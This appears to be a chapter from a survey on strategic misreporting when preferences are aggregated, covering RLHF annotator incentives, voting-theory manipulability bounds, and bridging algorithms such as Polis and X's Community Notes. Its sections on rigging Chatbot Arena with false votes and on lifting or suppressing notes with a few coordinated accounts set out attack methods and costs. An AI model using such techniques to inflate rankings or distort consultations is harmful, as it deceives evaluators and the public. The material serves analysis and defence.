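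Drivers who want future influence have a reason to report honestly. Suppose a driver believes there is a 70% chance that a road is congested, and the penalty is the squared error. The expected penalty is 0.30 for reporting 100% and 0.21 for reporting 70%. Hao and Duan prove that honest reporting is optimal under their own update rule.

Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, the total shortfall compared with always following the most accurate driver. With their mechanism, regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 multiplies total regret by about 10 at most, so average regret per round falls to about a tenth or less. Under the median, regret can grow in proportion to T even if every driver is honest, because the median doesn't adjust to favor the most accurate driver. A popular statistical method for estimating annotators' reliability has the same weakness.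 Hao and Duan also extend their mechanism to the case where only one driver reports in each round.

They tested their mechanisms by fine-tuning language models on real datasets and report significant gains over the alternatives. Of the proposals in this section, theirs has the most direct support from real language models, but only for questions that have a correct answer. Hao and Duan state this restriction explicitly and note that even ordinary crowdsourcing platforms usually have no equivalent of the road detectors.

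Kleine Buening and colleagues also object that an earlier version of this work assumes annotators want to influence the combined estimate, while real annotators care about what the trained model does.

No measurement can show whether a chatbot should have given the painkiller doses. A developer could treat the majority's view or its own as the truth, but annotators who honestly disagreed would then lose influence and learn to report the expected answer. Testing annotators on factual questions and trusting the accurate ones on moral questions wouldn't work either, because someone with an agenda can answer every factual question correctly and still misreport their moral views.

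### Repeated training and the owner's first move

Feedback can also enter a model through what people do with its output. Users share and upvote some responses, these end up in the next training set, and the cycle repeats. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an Owner, who filters what the model learns from, and a Public, which filters the model's output after release. Both choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. According to one of the paper's theorems, neither side can get a better long-run outcome by lying than by reporting honestly.

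This result is consistent with the impossibility theorems because the players are so unequal. According to the other results in *The Alignment Game*, the process always ends with whichever of the Owner's favourite outputs the Public likes most. The Owner has no reason to lie because it always gets its way, and the Public has no reason to lie because its report matters only for choosing among outputs that the Owner ranks equally. If the Owner has a single favourite, the Public has no influence. The Owner is therefore a dictator in the sense of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which allows dictatorships to be strategyproof.

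The theorem also treats the Public as one player with one set of preferences. Real users disagree, and a user might upvote a response they dislike to keep a worse one out of the training data. Whether this helps them depends on how the platform combines millions of individual reactions, and the theorem does not model that step.

Falahati and colleagues ran their game with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The Owner and the Public preferred responses of certain lengths, such as exactly four words, and the researchers tracked the average length over rounds of training. When both wanted four words, the model settled at that length within ten rounds. The tests support the predictions about the outcome of training, but both players followed their true preferences, so the experiments did not test whether either could have gained by lying.

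## How often a misreport pays and how many people it takes

The Borda count, the Schulze method and ordinary RLHF all give somebody a reason to lie in some situation. A developer could accept this if such situations hardly ever arose, or if a successful lie needed more people than anyone could organise.

### The odds for one person

Most of the theory assumes that each participant independently picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. Real opinions don't look like this, but the assumption lets researchers count how many elections a participant could gain from misreporting in.

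Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, draw an election at random, pick one voter and replace that voter's ballot with another random one. A voter's manipulation power is the chance that this blind change produces a winner the voter really prefers. If M₁ to Mₙ are the manipulation powers of the n voters, the theorem is

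M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ ≥ C ε⁶

where C is a positive constant and ε measures how far the rule is from the exceptions that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem allows. For ε to be 0.1, for example, every option must win at least 10% of all possible elections, and turning the rule into a dictatorship must mean changing the winner in at least 10% of them.

The theorem guarantees a total amount of manipulation power that doesn't depend on the number of participants, n, so the guaranteed average per person falls as 1/n. No theorem could guarantee each person a constant amount, because under plurality a single voter can gain by misreporting in at most a share of elections of order 1/√n. Friedgut and colleagues warn that the constant C is extremely small, so the general version is informative only for enormous electorates. For rules that treat all options alike, they prove a stronger bound with a more reasonable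 constant.

Later theorems cover more options. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, handle four or more, again for rules that treat options alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, drop that condition and show that, with k options, somebody can gain by lying in at least this share of elections:

ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶)

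With 1,000 participants and three options, this bound is less than 1 in 10³¹⁹ even if ε is 1, which is too small to be a useful guarantee about a real consultation. Mossel and Rácz say that the bound isn't tight and that they didn't try to improve it. They wanted to show that the chance shrinks only as a fixed power of n and k, since an exponential decline would have made misreports that help the participant much harder to find.

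*The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) estimates the chance that a random election with n participants contains a coalition of at most B people who could all gain by misreporting. For many common rules, including the Borda count and instant runoff, that chance is of order B/√n until B reaches about √n. For one person misreporting among 1,000 participants, B/√n is about 3%. The theorem leaves out a constant factor that depends on the rule, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

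### How many people a coalition needs

The square root comes from the way random votes cancel out. If 1,000 people each toss a coin to choose between two options, the gap between the two totals will typically be around √1,000, or 32 votes. With a million people it will be around 1,000 votes. A coalition that can shift about that many votes has a fair chance of deciding the result.

In a large electorate of n voters, a coalition much smaller than √n almost never has any influence, while one much larger than √n can almost always elect whichever option it likes. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proved a version of this for rules that award points for each place in a ranking, and Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer extended it to almost all common rules. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) summarises both results. Ignoring constants,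 the threshold is about 32 people out of 1,000 and 1,000 out of a million, so the share needed falls from about 3% to 0.1%.

There is no sharp jump at the threshold. Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, simulated elections in which each person vetoes one of three options and the option with the fewest vetoes wins. The votes had random weights, and Walsh ran 10,000 elections for each setting. When m manipulators joined n other voters, the chance that their chosen option won was close to

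1 − ⅔ e^(−m/√n)

With no manipulators, the option wins one third of the time. With 1,000 other voters, 32 manipulators raise its chance of winning to about 76%, and 64 raise it to about 91%. For instant runoff, *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) found that a coalition of about √n voters, where n is the number of voters, could elect a randomly chosen candidate roughly half the time.

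Mossel and colleagues prove that the transition is smooth for nearly all common rules, under four assumptions:

- The number of options stays fixed as the number of participants grows.
- The rule treats all participants alike.
- Participants' ballots are independent draws from the same distribution, in which every ranking has some chance of appearing.
- Every option keeps a real chance of winning, however many people take part.

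The last assumption fails when one option is clearly more popular. Its lead then grows in proportion to n, while the random part of the gap grows only as √n, so the coalition must be a fixed share of the participants. Xia (2012), in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?*, shows that for common rules in large elections, the number of votes someone must change to get the result they want is almost always zero, of order √n or of order n, unless no number is enough. The theorem doesn't establish which case is most common.

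The painkiller vote shows how a consultation's size can determine which case it falls into. Suppose the developer draws participants at random from a population whose opinions are split as they were among the original 100. Under the Borda count, the warning's expected lead over the full answer is 0.04n points, and random sampling typically shifts that lead by about √n points. With 100 participants, the expected lead is 4 and the typical shift is 10, so the full answer often wins by chance and a few liars can change the result. With 100,000 participants, the lead is about 4,000, give or take 316, and supporters of the full answer need around 4,000 liars to win. The expected lead and the typical shift are equal at 625 participants, which is close to the size of many real consultations.

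The independence assumption is also doubtful. People who follow the same news or belong to the same movement tend to shift together. That usually makes the gaps between options larger than √n, so a small coalition would have less power than the theory predicts. But a movement whose members already vote together is well placed to organise a coalition.

### Strategyproofness in the large

The economists Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish proposed a weaker standard for exercises with many participants. A rule is strategyproof in the large if the most a participant can expect to gain by misreporting shrinks towards zero as the number of participants grows. The definition assumes that the others' reports are drawn independently from a distribution that gives every possible report some chance of appearing. The participant may know this distribution but not what each person will report.

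An auction where winners pay what they bid fails even this test, because a bidder can save money by bidding less than the item is worth to them, however many others take part. Common voting rules pass, because with n voters, one ballot's chance of changing the result falls roughly as 1/√n. Taking the mean of everyone's preferred level of caution on a scale from 0 to 100 also passes, because with 1,000 participants, nobody can move the mean by more than 0.1.

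But exaggerating takes no effort on such a scale, and people may do it for a gain of 0.1. If most do, the mean can be far from what honest reports would have produced. The standard works best when lying takes some effort, such as finding out how others will vote, so that a tiny expected gain isn't worth the trouble.

It also considers only one changed report at a time. A coalition that makes up a fixed share of the participants becomes stronger as the exercise grows:

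| Participants | Square root of the number | Members in a 1% coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

When the options are about equally popular, a coalition of 1% of participants is probably too small to decide a vote among 1,000 people, but it is ten times the threshold for deciding one among a million. Inviting more people therefore protects a developer against individual liars, but not against a movement that can mobilise 1% of participants.

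### Making the lie hard to find

In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested another defence, which is to make beneficial misreports hard to find. They constructed a voting rule for which finding one is NP-hard. In 1991, Bartholdi and Orlin proved that finding one is also NP-hard under the single transferable vote, the family of rules that includes instant runoff.

This defence is limited because NP-hardness concerns the worst case, while a manipulator has to solve only one election. Walsh (2010), in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, doubts that computational complexity is any barrier in practice.

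Walsh's earlier simulations of the veto rule show how unusual the hard cases can be. In one, everyone outside the coalition has vetoed its favourite option, and the coalition's members have votes of different weights that add up to exactly twice the weight of all the other votes. To win, they must split into two groups of exactly equal weight, one to veto each of the two rival options, and finding such a split can take a very long time. But if a single outsider with a vote of similar weight votes at random, the problem becomes easy. Walsh argues that in most elections, by the time a coalition is big enough to matter, the options' scores are so far apart that it can see at once whether it will succeed. The difficulty also depends on votes having unequal weights, and consultations about AI normally give everyone one vote.

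Isaksson and colleagues conclude that computational hardness can't completely prevent people from finding profitable lies. When ballots are uniformly random, shuffling four neighbouring options on one person's ballot succeeds often enough that a computer can find a profitable lie by trial and error. Friedgut and colleagues point out that this result isn't conclusive, because real ballots aren't uniformly random and a few voters may have nearly all the opportunities to lie profitably.

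*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) defends the study of worst cases, correctly arguing that nobody can show a problem is usually hard without first showing that it is sometimes hard. But *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) cites a long list of results against the claim that manipulation is usually hard, and calls computational hardness an ineffective barrier in many settings. Even with ten options on the ballot, an ordinary computer can try all of the roughly 3.6 million rankings.

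### How many honest votes a lie is worth

Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, compare lying with finding like-minded people to vote honestly. A rule's manipulation leverage is the smallest number k such that, whatever ballots people have cast, adding k or more copies of a participant's honest ballot gives that participant a result at least as good as their best lie would.

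In the painkiller vote, after four supporters of the full answer have ranked the warning lower than they honestly would, a fifth can break the 136–136 tie by doing the same. The full answer would also win, by 138 points to 137, if the fifth voted honestly and a friend with the same preferences joined and did too, so the fifth misreport changes the outcome in the same way as one extra honest vote.

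Under the Borda count with m options, a participant does at least as well by adding m − 2 extra honest ballots to their own as by lying. Suppose a lie makes X win, and let Z be any option the participant likes less than X. The false ballot puts X at most m − 1 points ahead of Z, and an honest ballot puts X at least 1 point ahead. The lie therefore improves X's position against Z by at most m − 2 points, and m − 2 extra honest ballots improve it by at least that much. So Z can't win with the honest ballots either, and the winner is X or something the participant likes better.

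Most other rules do much worse by this measure:

| Rule | Manipulation leverage with n participants and m options | With 1,000 participants and 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | m − 2 | 8 |
| Plurality | (n − 1)/2, rounded up | 500 |
| Maximin, which picks the option whose worst head-to-head result is best | about n(m − 2)/(m − 1) | about 889 |
| Copeland | at least n − 2 | 998 or 999 |
| Instant runoff | n − 1 | 999 |

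The Schulze method's leverage is between 500 and 999 in the same example, because any option that a majority ranks first always wins. Plurality has lower leverage than the Borda count only when there are many options and few participants. With 11 people and 10 options, for instance, plurality's leverage is 5 and the Borda count's is 8. Berker and colleagues also prove a new impossibility theorem. If a rule treats participants alike and makes it possible for any option to win, it can't guarantee a leverage below m − 2 for electorates of every size. The Borda count is therefore the best possible rule by this standard.

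Suppose every participant can choose between lying and adding k honest copies of their own ballot. Under the Borda count, if k is m − 2, adding the honest copies is never worse than lying, whatever the others do. If no single limit on leverage holds for every number of participants, there may be no k for which honesty by everyone is stable, even with only three voters.

However, manipulation leverage describes the worst election a rule allows, and a particular vote can be very different. Overturning the honest result of the painkiller vote took five liars under the Borda count and 41 under the Schulze method. Five extra honest supporters of the full answer would have been enough under either rule. So a lie had about as much effect as an extra honest vote under the Borda count and far less under the Schulze method, the opposite of what the table suggests. The definition of manipulation leverage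 also compares one liar with honest copies of that person, whereas the 41 liars would have had to act together.

Extra honest votes can even backfire. In one of Berker and colleagues' examples, 27 people choose among five options by instant runoff. Four extra copies of one voter's honest ballot elect that voter's second choice, but ten extra copies elect their last choice. If a developer selects participants at random and checks their identities, participants can't bring in friends to add votes. Manipulation leverage is then useful for comparing rules, but it is a poor guide to what a participant could do instead of misreporting.

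### False votes on chatbot leaderboards

On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called LMArena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, as many developers do in RLHF, but uses the scores to rank the models. A high rank is good publicity, so companies have a motive to cheat.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues simulated false voting on a copy of the site's records of about 1.7 million votes. They assumed a manipulator could tell with 95% accuracy whether one of the two answers came from the model being promoted. The manipulator voted only when they detected that model, and then chose its answer regardless of quality.

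| Change in the model's rank | False votes needed |
|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 |

Even moving a model from fifth place to first took votes equal to less than 0.2% of those Chatbot Arena had already collected. But it would have required about 206,000 prompts, because the site picks the two models at random and the target model seldom appears. Those extra prompts give the site's operators a chance to notice the manipulator. The researchers estimated that an attack would cost about $440 if the site had no defences. Chatbot Arena already had some protection against automated voting, and its operators told the researchers they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

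Requiring users to log in, limiting how often they can vote and making them prove they are human all make false votes harder to cast. Huang, Nasr and colleagues also tested a statistical defence that compares each user's votes with those of ordinary users. It caught manipulators who voted at random when their model wasn't involved, but missed those who followed the published ranking instead. The site could catch these too by publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking and looking for people who follow its errors. Adding more errors would catch more of them but make the ranking less useful to everyone else. None of these defences stops a company from paying a large number of real people to vote.

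A manipulator can promote a model more efficiently by also voting strategically on pairs that don't include it than by voting only when it appears. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that a few hundred votes could improve a model's rank this way. The strategy works because Bradley–Terry scores behave like Borda scores, so a rival's score depends on how it does against all the other models.

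In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on about 100,000 votes. False votes amounting to less than 2% of the total moved many models up two or three places. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, which is faster than under the square-root rule, because that rule applies only when the options are about equally popular. Some models are better than others, so their leads grow with the number of votes, as the warning's lead did in the larger painkiller votes.

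Fleisig and colleagues also propose giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models. They tested this against a different trick, in which someone submits copies of other models to push a favourite up the table. The largest possible gain fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. They did not test whether the new weights protect against false votes.

### When strategic voting helps

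Strategic voting can also lead to a better decision when people disagree partly because they have seen different evidence. Suppose 100 people vote on whether a chatbot should withhold certain instructions. Twenty would always withhold them, 20 would always give them out, and the other 60 want to withhold them only if they are dangerous. Nobody knows whether they are, but each person has seen some evidence. If the instructions are dangerous, 80% of people have seen alarming evidence, and even if they are harmless, 60% have.

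| How the 60 vote | Votes to withhold if dangerous | Votes to withhold if harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows their own evidence | 68 | 56 |
| A quarter of those with alarming evidence vote against it | 56 | 47 |

If all 60 follow their own evidence, the chatbot can be expected to withhold harmless instructions, although 80 of the 100 people would object if they knew the instructions were harmless. If some of those with alarming evidence vote against that evidence, the majority is right on average whether or not the instructions are harmless. They have a selfish reason to do so. A vote changes the outcome only when the others are evenly split, and if everyone else follows their own evidence, an even split is much more likely when the instructions are harmless. A careful voter therefore trusts the alarming evidence less.

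Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting*, prove a general version that also allows for coalitions. When no group could gain more than a negligible amount by changing its votes together, the probability that the vote matches the decision of a fully informed majority approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Voters who simply follow their own evidence achieve this only if the evidence isn't too lopsided for the voting threshold.

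The result applies only to a choice between two options whose merits depend on a hidden fact. Each camp with fixed views must be too small to decide the vote alone. The voters must receive independent evidence and know how reliable it is and how many people belong to each camp. They must also be unable to discuss their evidence before voting. A vote on whether certain information is hazardous might come close to meeting these conditions. The painkiller vote doesn't, because it had three options and people disagreed about what they wanted rather than about the facts.

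## Tests of bridging rules on simulated and real ratings

A majority vote or a Borda count gives every ballot the same weight. A bridging rule gives more weight to support from people who usually disagree with each other, so the effect of a vote depends on who casts it. That might protect a consultation against an organised majority, since a thousand like-minded people can't make a statement win by numbers alone. It also gives participants a new reason to misreport which side they are on, because the rule infers this from their votes.

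### How Polis scores a statement

Polis, which collected the votes for the public constitution in 2023, groups participants by how they vote, without asking which camp they belong to. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes the method. The software records each person's votes as a row of numbers, with 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It compresses these rows into points on a flat map, so that people who vote alike lie close together, and divides the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that fits best. Participants can see where they stand in relation to the groups, according to *Opinion Groups*, a page by The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis.

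The Computational Democracy Project also publishes the formula for its bridging score, called group-informed consensus. For each group, it estimates the chance that a random member agrees with a statement:

estimated agreement = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The score is the product of these estimates across all groups. The added 1 and 2 give a group that hasn't voted yet an estimate of ½ and stop two or three early votes from producing an extreme result.

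Suppose one group has 80 participants and another has 20, and everyone votes on a statement. If 70 people in the large group and 15 in the small group agree, the statement's score is (71/82) × (16/22), or about 0.63.

| What changes | Agree in large group | Agree in small group | Score | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 0.63 | 85% |
| Five in the large group switch to "disagree" | 65 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 0.59 | 80% |
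| Five in the small group switch to "disagree" | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 0.43 | 80% |
| Five opponents count as members of the small group | 70 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 0.55 | 85% |

Five people switching to "disagree" do far more damage in the small group than in the large one. If a rival statement has a score of 0.50 and only one place is left, four members of the small group can put the rival ahead by switching, while the large group would need 15.

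In the last row, nobody has changed their vote on this statement, but its score drops from 0.63 to 0.55 because five people who opposed it all along are now counted in the small group, based on their votes on other statements. So a participant who wants to lower a statement's score has a reason to care which group the software puts them in, which depends on how they vote on the other statements.

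A bridging rule violates the first of Dietrich and List's two conditions by design, because the result on a statement also depends on votes on other statements. The rule must use those votes to identify whether the statement's supporters usually disagree with each other.

Organisers can avoid this by fixing the groups in advance. Remesh, another platform for large consultations, typically does so and scores a statement by its approval in the group that likes it least. In one peacebuilding project, the groups were Israelis and Palestinians. Participants can't change groups by voting differently, though they could still lie about who they are. The statement above would score 0.75 under this rule. Five defections in the large group would leave the score unchanged, while five in the small group would cut it to 0.50.

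### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes is the fact-checking system of the social network X, which launched it in 2021 as Birdwatch. Contributors write short notes that add context to posts they think are misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Meta, TikTok and Google now run similar systems.

The algorithm doesn't sort people into groups. It places every rater and every note on a single scale and predicts each rating with this formula:

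predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The global mean reflects how favourable ratings are in general, and the rater intercept reflects how lenient this rater is. The two factors are the rater's and the note's positions on the scale. The algorithm infers them from the ratings alone, and they usually correspond to political orientation. If the rater and the note lean the same way, the product of their factors is positive and the formula predicts a better rating. The note intercept captures the support that lenient raters and a shared outlook don't explain. X shows a note to the public only if its intercept exceeds about 0.40.

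The algorithm chooses all these numbers together to bring its predictions as close as possible to the real ratings, with a penalty that pulls every number towards zero unless the data justify a larger value. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes this for a single note as fitting a straight line to a graph. Each point's height is a rating minus the global mean and the rater's intercept, and its horizontal position is the rater's factor. The slope of the best-fitting line is the note's factor, and its height at zero, where a neutral rater would be, is the note's intercept.

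Suppose 90 raters have a factor of −0.5 and ten have a factor of 0.5. The global mean and every rater's intercept are each 0.17, which is typical of X. Subtracting both makes a "helpful" rating count as 0.66 and a "not helpful" rating as −0.34. All 90 raters on the left find the note helpful, and the ten on the right don't. Ignoring the penalty, the line falls from 0.66 on the left to −0.34 on the right, and its height at a factor of zero is 0.16. The note therefore fails, although 90% of raters found it helpful.

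Another 500 "helpful" ratings from the left would not have moved the line. But if five of the ten raters on the right had found the note helpful, the average on that side would have been 0.16, the line's height at zero would have been 0.41, and X would have shown the note.

This system has the same weakness as Polis. X has to infer contributors' outlooks from their past ratings, and contributors choose which notes they rate and how. If people under common direction have rated other notes as though they disagreed with each other, their later agreement looks like agreement between people with different outlooks.

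New raters pose a related problem. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the penalty keeps a new rater's factor close to zero until enough ratings accumulate. The algorithm therefore treats new raters as neutral, and neutral raters have the most direct effect on a note's intercept. X can't simply remove the penalty, because a few chance ratings could then make a new rater look like an extremist.

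### Simulated raters who lie

Researchers can't tell from real ratings which notes deserved to pass or which raters lied. So Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. They set each note's true helpfulness and each rater's true outlook, then checked which notes the algorithm would publish. Most of their simulations had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, distributed among notes and raters much as they are on X.

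The first simulations used honest raters. When each of 2,000 raters rated each of 2,000 notes, the algorithm published all but 1.3% of the helpful notes. With a realistic number of ratings, it missed 30–40% of helpful notes in the mildest setting and more than 80% when raters differed widely in how lenient they were. Much of the algorithm's error therefore comes from sparse data and would occur even if nobody lied.

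Next, Truong and colleagues made some raters give bad ratings to notes they could see were helpful. When these raters targeted all helpful notes and made up about 12% of the total, the only notes that got through the system were unhelpful.

The algorithm has a filter meant to catch such people, which discards raters whose ratings match the final decision on a note less than two thirds of the time. The filter worked well while liars were fairly rare. When their share rose above about 12%, they changed so many decisions that their ratings matched the outcomes, and the filter no longer removed them.

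A political campaign would more likely target only the notes that hurt its own side. In the simulations, such a campaign had a visible effect once it included about 5% of raters. With about 20% of raters, it suppressed every helpful note it targeted, and the share of targeted notes that X would have published fell from around 20% to around 1%. Notes leaning the other way were unaffected. The share of raters needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes varied from 5% to 19%, depending on how polarised the raters were and whether they preferred to rate notes from their own side or the other.

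The X data on which Truong and colleagues modeled their simulation include about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be roughly 58,000 people. But their simulated campaign suppresses an entire side's notes. The average simulated note has 92 ratings, of which about five come from liars when liars make up 5% of raters, and about 18 when they make up 20%. A coalition that cared about a single note might need only a handful of members.

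The simulated liars also had advantages that real ones lack. They knew exactly which notes deserved to pass and, in the main tests of targeted campaigns, lied at every opportunity. When untargeted liars lied only about 70% of the time, they had to make up more than 20% of raters to break the system.

A campaign against one side might be detectable, because far fewer of that side's notes would be published. But X would need to know which way each note leans, and the algorithm's own estimates of those leanings become less accurate during such an attack. Truong and colleagues therefore suggest checking them with an outside method.

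### False ratings added to real notes

Selvam and colleagues used X's real data up to late January 2025, with 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. Only 7.9% of the notes had reached "helpful" status, and 88.1% still needed more ratings. The researchers selected notes less than two weeks old, because X locks the status of older ones. For each note, they calculated how many added ratings would lift its score above 0.40, assuming each rating had the greatest possible effect. They ran the calculations on a copy of the system and changed nothing on X.

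The table gives the share of notes that fewer than ten added ratings could lift over the threshold. In the middle column, the added raters hold only positions on the scale that accounts under common control reached in a separate simulation. In the last column, they can hold any position found among X's real raters.

| Note's score before the added ratings | Narrower range of positions | Full range of positions |
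|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (clearly unhelpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (not yet over the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper highlights the figure of 10.7% for notes with below-median scores, which depends on the more generous assumption. Nearly all the vulnerable notes in the lower half had scores between 0.13 and 0.24, where roughly one in five could be lifted. Many of these may be good notes that too few people have rated. None of the notes that raters had found clearly unhelpful could be lifted with so few ratings, which is probably the most reassuring result in the study.

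Good notes can also be easy to push down. Selvam and colleagues found that a handful of hostile ratings could drop many notes below the threshold.

They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. Suppose everyone who has rated a note is close to −0.5 on the scale and found it helpful. The line through their ratings is nearly flat, because there are no ratings from people elsewhere on the scale. Now someone at −1 rates the note as not helpful. The line has to drop sharply on the left to fit this rating, so it climbs towards the right, and its height at zero goes up. In effect, the algorithm treats the note as more appealing to people further to the right, although nobody on the right has rated it.

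This can happen only when the existing raters are tightly clustered on one side and the new rater is further out on the same side. The researchers call it rare, but it means that an honest critic can accidentally help a note they dislike, and that Community Notes also breaks Dietrich and List's second condition, that more support should never hurt.

### A manipulated note for about $30

Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note with ten ratings would cost $30.50. Of this, $30 pays for a month of phone service for ten accounts, since X requires a verified phone number, and 50 cents pays for the time spent rating the note.

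The true cost is probably higher. An account must be six months old before it can rate notes, and the estimate leaves out the time spent building up a rating history. At the same wage, that time alone could cost more than the phones. But a coalition could spread the cost by using the same accounts on many notes.

The estimate also covers only the core algorithm. X has other safeguards that the test left out:

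- It looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way, and can discard their ratings.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and notes that then fall short must gather more ratings.
- It requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the scale.
- It holds back notes that have only just passed, so that more people can rate them.

The first two work best against a group that reuses its accounts, which limits how far anyone could spread the cost. The third does little against raters who already appear to come from both sides. The calculation also ignores that once X displays a note, many more people see and rate it, and a bad one can lose its status.

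*Gaming Consensus* discloses that four of its seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI and that the lead author was once an intern there. These ties gave the team the means to fix the problem they had found, but also an interest in presenting it as fixable. X publishes its code and ratings, so outsiders can check the calculations on real notes. They can less easily check how well the unpublished parts of X's defences, such as account suspensions, work in practice.

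During the study, the team developed a new defence for X that relies on sampling. Most ratings come from people who found a note themselves, and a coalition can send all its members to the same note. X also asks contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a special feed. It now calculates a second score from these requested ratings alone and withholds a note if the two scores differ too much.

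If X asks one contributor in a hundred, a coalition needs about 1,000 accounts to get ten of them into the sample, which would raise the cost from about $30 to about $3,000. This figure is calculated, and the paper doesn't report how the defence has performed since X introduced it. The calculation assumes that a coalition's members are no more likely than others to answer a request, but they might answer every time while most honest contributors ignore the notification.

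### Giving more weight to reliable raters

Goyal and colleagues propose changing the formula. They multiply each note's intercept by a number for each rater that measures how closely that person's past ratings have followed the quality of notes, after accounting for the person's outlook. People whose ratings reflect only their politics, or nothing at all, then have less influence on a note's score.

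They tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Most raters' influence hardly changed. The rater at the first percentile counted for about half as much as before, and the one at the 99th percentile for about one and a half times as much. The new method also needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy, so it could speed up decisions as well as protect them.

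To test the new method's resistance to coalitions, the researchers formed 100 groups of 10 to 80 real raters from the same side of the scale. They added false ratings in which each group marked highly rated notes from the other side as not helpful. These ratings moved the targeted notes' scores 8–39% less under the new method than under the current one, measured by the average squared change, which is a useful reduction but leaves most of the damage.

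Giving more weight to raters whose ratings the algorithm predicts well would have made things worse, even though it is a more obvious method, since statisticians often give more weight to sources with small errors. Goyal and colleagues found that the most predictable raters tended to be the most partisan, because the algorithm can almost always predict the ratings of a person who always sides with their own camp.

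They don't claim that their method is strategyproof, and they warn that a reputation score gives people a reason to manipulate it. Someone can rate honestly for months to build up influence, then use it to sway one note that matters to them. The method also has no outside standard of quality. It checks raters against a score calculated from everyone's ratings, whereas Hao and Duan could check drivers' reports against detectors in the road. A person who honestly judges notes by a different standard from most others will therefore lose influence, as a dishonest rater would.

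### Is bridging harder to manipulate than counting votes?

A bridging rule does protect against a campaign that can recruit only from its own group. In the earlier example of two groups on Polis, if 76 of the 80 people in the large group support a statement but only two of the 20 in the small group do, the statement's score is 0.13. If another 100 supporters join the large group, total support rises from 78% to 89%, but the score stays at 0.13.

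But suppose only ten supporters join, and the software puts them in the small group. The score then jumps to 0.38, although total support rises by just two percentage points. Bridging therefore rewards a coalition less for its size and more for its apparent diversity. Appearing diverse is hard for an ordinary political movement, whose members may be unwilling to spend weeks voting against their own beliefs. It is easier for someone who controls many accounts and doesn't care how they vote on other matters.

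Blocking a statement is easier than falsely promoting one, which takes a coalition whose members seem to come from different sides. Members of just one side can block a statement while voting honestly on everything else. The four people in the small group who blocked a statement with 85% support didn't have to disguise their views. The campaigns in the simulations by Truong and colleagues were also of this kind. So bridging probably protects better against false consensus than against false opposition.

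None of these studies compared bridging with a simple vote count on the same data, so they don't show which resists manipulation better overall. Ovadya and Thorburn thought in 2023 that bridging might have either more or fewer vulnerabilities than other ways of ranking. Later evidence suggests the answer depends on the type of attack. Bridging rules can't be fully strategyproof, because Gibbard's theorem applies to them too.

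Most of the defences have a price, as Selvam and colleagues acknowledge for several of them:

| Defence | How it hinders false ratings | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter identity checks | Each extra account costs more | Some honest people can't or won't take part |
| A higher threshold, or more ratings per note | A coalition needs more members | Good notes appear later or not at all |
| Secret code and data | Outsiders can't easily work out a rater's position | Nobody outside can find or report flaws |
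| More than one scale of outlook | False diversity may be harder to create | The algorithm may mistake differences in tone or humour for political divides |
| Asking a random sample | A coalition needs many accounts to get enough of them into the sample | A good note may have to wait for the sample to answer |
| More weight for raters with a good record | Careless and hostile raters lose influence | So do honest people with unusual standards |

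Speed matters for fact-checking. Truong and colleagues cite a finding that notes on X took 26 hours on average to appear, by which time most people who would ever see the post had probably seen it. A developer writing principles for a model can wait a few weeks, so it could use the slower defences.

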